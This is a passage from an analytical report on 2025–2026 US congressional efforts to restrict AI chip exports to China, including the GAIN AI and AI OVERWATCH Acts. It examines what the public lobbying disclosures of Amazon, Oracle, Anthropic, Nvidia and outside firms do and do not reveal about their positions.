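Both sides of the 2025 debate can find support in that forecast. Howell had predicted that controls would hand the market to Huawei, and Huawei's share did grow. But Mills attributes the shift partly to Beijing's decision to steer purchases towards Chinese suppliers, and it continued after Washington had moved to allow sales of a better chip. If Chinese companies were not placing large orders for the H200, a rule giving American buyers priority would have made little difference in 2026.

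### From a priority rule to a ban

As of June 2026, Congress Docket, an unofficial bill tracker, showed no action on the sponsors' standalone bills after S. 3150 was referred to the Banking Committee and H.R. 5885 to Foreign Affairs. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Supporters of tighter controls turned to bills that limit sales to China directly. When the GAIN AI Act was dropped, Bloomberg reported that lawmakers were already working on the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Act, which would have written the existing limits on chip sales to China into law. The measures that congressional leaders later chose for the fiscal 2027 defence bill do not include the SAFE Act, but they include the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875 in the House), which has much the same purpose.

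Banks took up that bill in the Senate. In mid-July 2026 he "secured the inclusion" of the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's defence bill, according to *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) from WBIW, a radio station in his home state of Indiana. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported the same week that legislators were moving to add three export-control measures to the defence bill, and that China objected.

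The bill was not as far along as the phrase "secured the inclusion" suggests. The Armed Services Committee had already sent its defence bill, S. 4784, to the full Senate on 15 June (Bill Sponsor, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed one. A Reuters report of 10 November, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access To* (2026), still described the three measures as slated for "possible inclusion".

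Nvidia and AMD tried to stop the provisions, much as Nvidia had with the GAIN AI Act. Mills, citing Politico, wrote at the end of September that both companies had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials and wanted the administration to press lawmakers to remove or soften the measures. They argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's efforts to build its own chips.

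This time the lobbying appears to have failed. On 3 December 2026, exactly a year after Huang's meetings with Trump and the Republican senators, Scott approved adding all three measures to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico describing this as the first time he had signalled support for them. According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and needed only Scott's approval.

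The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese AI companies that rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML.

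None of the three 2026 measures was law by 4 December. Leaders had not released the final text, although Bloomberg expected it within days. The GAIN AI Act was dropped at about this point in the previous year's negotiation, but it lacked the agreement that the 2026 measures have.

The reversal is some evidence that Nvidia's opposition alone was not enough to defeat a chip bill. The comparison is imperfect because the politics had changed. Reuters reported that lawmakers and advocates thought the measures more likely to pass after news of Huang's past relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). At the Senate hearing, held on the day of Scott's decision, Huang also acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into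 China.

As reported, none of the three measures revives the priority rule. American cloud providers might still gain if fewer chips went to China, but they would have no legal claim to be served first. The limits on remote access could even reduce their business, because they rent out chips in foreign data centres. The reports on the 2026 measures name Nvidia and AMD as opponents and give no position for Amazon or Microsoft.

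## What the lobbying filings show about Amazon, Nvidia and the others

Amazon's reported conversations with Senate staff were private, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that lobby Congress to file public reports. A company with its own lobbyists files a form called an LD-2 within 20 days of the end of each quarter, and a lobbying firm files a separate LD-2 for each client. The filings for late 2025 show that some companies listed the GAIN AI Act among their lobbying issues, but not which side they took.

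### What an LD-2 contains

The form begins with one dollar total for the quarter. A company with in-house lobbyists reports its expenses, and a hired firm reports its income from the client. Both are good-faith estimates, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A company can calculate its expenses using the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act or those in the tax code, which also count lobbying of state legislatures, so two companies' totals may not cover quite the same activity.

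The filer then completes a page for each general issue area, such as trade or defence, listing the specific issues, the houses of Congress and federal agencies contacted, the lobbyists who did the work, and their relevant past government jobs. Under the Act, filers must give bill numbers as far as practicable, which leaves them considerable room to describe their work in general terms.

An LD-2 form can show at most that Amazon's lobbyists worked on the GAIN AI Act. It has no box for supporting or opposing a bill, and it doesn't divide the money between issue areas or bills. It records contact with the "U.S. Senate" without naming the senator, the staff member or the date. It therefore cannot confirm the central claim in the Wall Street Journal's story, that officials at Amazon's cloud unit told Senate staff they supported the Act.

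### Amazon's reports

Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter of 2025, signed by Brian Huseman on 20 January 2026, does not name the GAIN AI Act, S. 3150 or H.R. 5885. It lists expenses of $4,590,000 for 22 issue areas, from postal rates and drones to pharmacy policy.

The closest entry is on the trade page, which lists "export controls" and domestic semiconductor manufacturing and research along with tariffs, customs, sanctions and China. Amazon listed 17 lobbyists on trade, who contacted both houses of Congress and ten executive bodies, including the Commerce Department and the National Security Council. A conversation about the GAIN AI Act would fit under this entry, but the words "export controls" aren't evidence that Amazon worked on the bill, because it evidently carries the paragraph over from one quarter to the next. Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2025) from 22 July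 contains the same trade paragraph word for word, and Banks and Warren did not file their amendment until six weeks later.

Five other pages list implementation of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which Trump signed two weeks before the quarter ended and which did not contain the chip provision. Amazon's lobbying on the bill probably began before the signing and may well have gone on all autumn, because two of those pages had listed the NDAA as a draft bill in July, and Amazon seems to have replaced the draft with the finished law when it updated the text. But the five pages concern cybersecurity, government procurement, defence and intelligence technology, and none mentions chip exports.

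The omission is slight evidence against Amazon having campaigned hard for the bill. Amazon lists other AI bills, including the CREATE AI Act and the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, so a long lobbying effort on the GAIN AI Act should have appeared too. The report also covers cloud policy in some detail, so Amazon probably didn't leave the bill out because AWS is a separate part of the business.

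A few conversations about the bill, however, might not show up in the filing. A company has to list only the issues its lobbyists work on, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act generally excludes employees who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying. The Journal attributed the support to officials at the cloud unit, who may or may not have been lobbyists under that definition. Amazon could also have regarded the bill as one of the "export controls" it had already listed. And because the Journal did not date the conversations, they could have taken place in September and so belong in the third-quarter report.

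Amazon spent $4.4 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), so its total rose by only about 4 percent in the quarter when the bill's fate was decided. The filings site congress.wiki reproduces two issue descriptions from a third-quarter report that appear to be Amazon's, because they closely match its usual wording. Neither mentions the GAIN AI Act, but they cover consumer data and cloud procurement, not trade, which is where Amazon lists export controls. Any outside firm that lobbied for Amazon or AWS would have filed its own report, which could mention the bill even if Amazon's does not.

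### Companies that named the bill

Oracle, also a cloud provider, reported $2,320,000 for the fourth quarter in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) and listed specific bills. On its computer-industry page, it named both H.R. 5885 and S. 3150, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill about foreign access to controlled technology over the internet. Oracle's trade page, like Amazon's, refers to export controls only in general terms.

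Oracle's filing names the GAIN AI Act but doesn't show whether its lobbyists wanted the bill to pass, fail or change. Oracle had much the same commercial reasons as Amazon to like the bill, but the press reports about Amazon and Microsoft don't give Oracle's position. Amazon reportedly supported the bill, though its own filing doesn't name it.

Another fourth-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed from 548 Market Street in San Francisco, lists "H.R.5885 - GAIN AI Act of 2025; all provisions". It is almost certainly Anthropic's. Two of its five lobbyists, Rachel Appleton and Jared Powell, appear in a profile of Anthropic's lobbying by Legis1, a site that follows Congress. Legis1 puts the company's in-house spending in the third quarter at $1.01 million. Both Legis1 and Axios include the GAIN AI Act among the company's issues. Companies could report work on the proposal that quarter even though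 its sponsors had not yet introduced it as separate bills with their own numbers.

The words "all provisions" describe how much of the bill the lobbying covered, not whether Anthropic endorsed it. The same words follow the SPEED Act, an infrastructure permitting bill, in the same report. The filing shows that Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, but the evidence that the company supported it still comes from the Journal's unnamed sources and Anthropic's record on chip controls.

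Trade groups lobby on bills too. *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed by Christopher Mohr, president of the Software & Information Industry Association, lists H.R. 5885 among proposals on semiconductor export controls. A trade group's member doesn't have to name the bill in its own filing unless its own lobbyists also worked on it.

Axios reports that Microsoft spent $2 million on lobbying in the third quarter. It mentions AI and trade among the issues that Microsoft and the other big technology companies lobby on, but does not connect Microsoft's spending with the GAIN AI Act. Even a filing that named the bill would add little to the Journal's report, because Microsoft's support was already public.

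### Nvidia's reports

Nvidia's opposition was well known by the start of the fourth quarter. On 23 October, Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that Senator Banks was revising the proposal and said he had "made it stronger in a lot of ways". Yet Nvidia's lobbying report for that quarter does not name the GAIN AI Act either.

When Nvidia filed the report in January 2026, Quiver Quantitative, a financial-data site, reproduced its issue descriptions. They list the Chip Security Act and both chambers' defence bills, "including S.A. 3505". The Banks–Warren amendment had a different number, SA 3714. The Senate numbers amendments in the order it receives them, and the Congressional Record (2025) for 1 August reaches SA 3456, so a senator must have filed SA 3505 between then and 2 September. Nvidia's description doesn't give the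 amendment's title or sponsor. It could equally have been an earlier draft of the priority rule or another chip proposal, such as a version of the Chip Security Act.

Nvidia's filing doesn't name the GAIN AI Act, but its entry for the defence bill covers the act, because the Senate's version of that bill contained it. Someone who searched the filing only for the act's name might conclude that Nvidia, its main opponent, had not lobbied on it. That is a good reason not to conclude the same about Amazon from a similar search. The comparison isn't exact, because Nvidia named the defence bill while it was still before Congress, whereas Amazon listed only the implementation of the finished law.

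Quiver Quantitative first reported Nvidia's fourth-quarter lobbying spending as $1,440,000, but a later page on its site gives $1,460,000 with identical issue descriptions. The later page includes share trades and analyst ratings up to the end of March 2026, so Nvidia probably filed an amended report that corrected the total. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

Nvidia spent $1,290,000 on lobbying in the next quarter. Its filing lists the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and Remote Access Security Acts and the fiscal 2027 defence bill, but not the GAIN AI Act (Nvidia, 2026). Congress had dropped that provision by then, and Nvidia's lobbyists were now working on the measures that might replace it.

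Nvidia also hired outside firms. BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported $120,000 from Nvidia for the fourth quarter, for advice and advocacy on "international trade in the semiconductor industry and artificial intelligence". The Vogel Group (2025) reported $40,000 for the third quarter. Neither firm named a bill. The Vogel Group stated that no specific legislation was pending "in 2025 Q1", although its report covered July to September and Nvidia became its client only in August. The sentence closely matches one in Nvidia's in-house reports, so someone seems to have copied it without updating the quarter. Another third-quarter report, listed on Quiver Quantitative, disclosed $80,000 of lobbying for Nvidia and named the House and Senate defence bills in connection with AI.

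The table compares these filings with the positions that the press reported.

| Company | Quarter | Amount | Names the GAIN AI Act? | Reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Q4 2025 | $4,590,000 | No | Private support, from unnamed sources |
| Microsoft | Q3 2025 | $2 million | Not mentioned in Axios's summary | Public support |
| Oracle | Q4 2025 | $2,320,000 | Yes, both separate bills | None reported |
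| Anthropic | Q3 2025 | $1.01 million | Yes, and H.R. 5885 in Q4 | Support, from unnamed sources |
| Nvidia, in-house | Q4 2025 | $1,440,000, later $1,460,000 | No, but names the defence bills | Opposed |
| BGR for Nvidia | Q4 2025 | $120,000 | No | Client opposed |
| Vogel Group for Nvidia | Q3 2025 | $40,000 | No | Client opposed |

### How much Nvidia spent against the bill

Press coverage put Nvidia's lobbying spending at about $3.5 million by November 2025 and $4.9 million for the whole year. Both totals match the quarterly figures. Nvidia spent close to $1 million in the first quarter, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, and $620,000 in the second and $1.9 million in the third, according to Axios. That comes to about $3.5 million through September, the latest period that could have been counted in November. The fourth quarter brings the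 total to a little over $4.9 million. Fees for BGR and the other outside firms should not be added, because a company's in-house total is supposed to include them.

Neither figure measures what Nvidia spent on the GAIN AI Act. The senators filed their amendment in September, and more than $1.5 million of the total came from the first half of the year, before the proposal was public. Nvidia was fighting other chip controls in the first quarter, and its spending was already far above the level of a year earlier, when it paid two firms $80,000 each, according to Wccftech.

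The third-quarter jump fits the bill's timing better, but only about four of the quarter's 13 weeks came after 2 September. The August deal on weaker chips for China fell in the same quarter, and Nvidia was also lobbying on energy, quantum computing and workforce policy. AMD raised its spending too, from $1.1 million to $1.5 million, and Axios lists its issues as the Chip Security Act, outbound investment and semiconductor subsidies. Nvidia's spending then fell by about 25% between October and December, when House and Senate negotiators were deciding whether to keep the provision. This suggests that total spending doesn't track effort on this one bill.

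The companies' lobbying totals don't show whether the bill's reported supporters outspent its main opponent on it. Amazon spent more than three times as much as Nvidia in the fourth quarter, and Oracle also spent more than Nvidia, but Amazon's money also paid for lobbying on taxes, labour law, health care and food benefits. A meeting between a chief executive and the president costs little and may matter more than months of work by junior lobbyists.

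### Former aides to Senator Wicker

BGR's report lists five lobbyists for Nvidia, and two used to work for Roger Wicker, who put the chip provision into the Senate's defence bill. Erskine Wells was Wicker's deputy chief of staff. Joseph Lai was his legislative director and military legislative assistant, and also worked on legislative affairs for a president. A third lobbyist, Dan Greenwood, previously handled relations with Congress for the White House and the National Security Council.

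Wells and Lai would be useful to a company that objects to part of the defence bill, because they would know how Wicker's office makes decisions and would probably find it easier than a stranger to get a meeting. The filing lists only the House and Senate as bodies contacted, so it doesn't show whether either of them spoke to Wicker or his staff about the GAIN AI Act or anything else.

The dates also weaken the case that Nvidia's lobbyists swayed Wicker. BGR began working for Nvidia on 14 August 2025, according to Senate lobbying records. Three weeks later, Wicker included the provision in his replacement text, against Nvidia's interests. The former aides could still have helped during the later negotiations with the House, but by then the White House campaign gave Wicker a reason to give up the provision regardless of whom Nvidia had hired.
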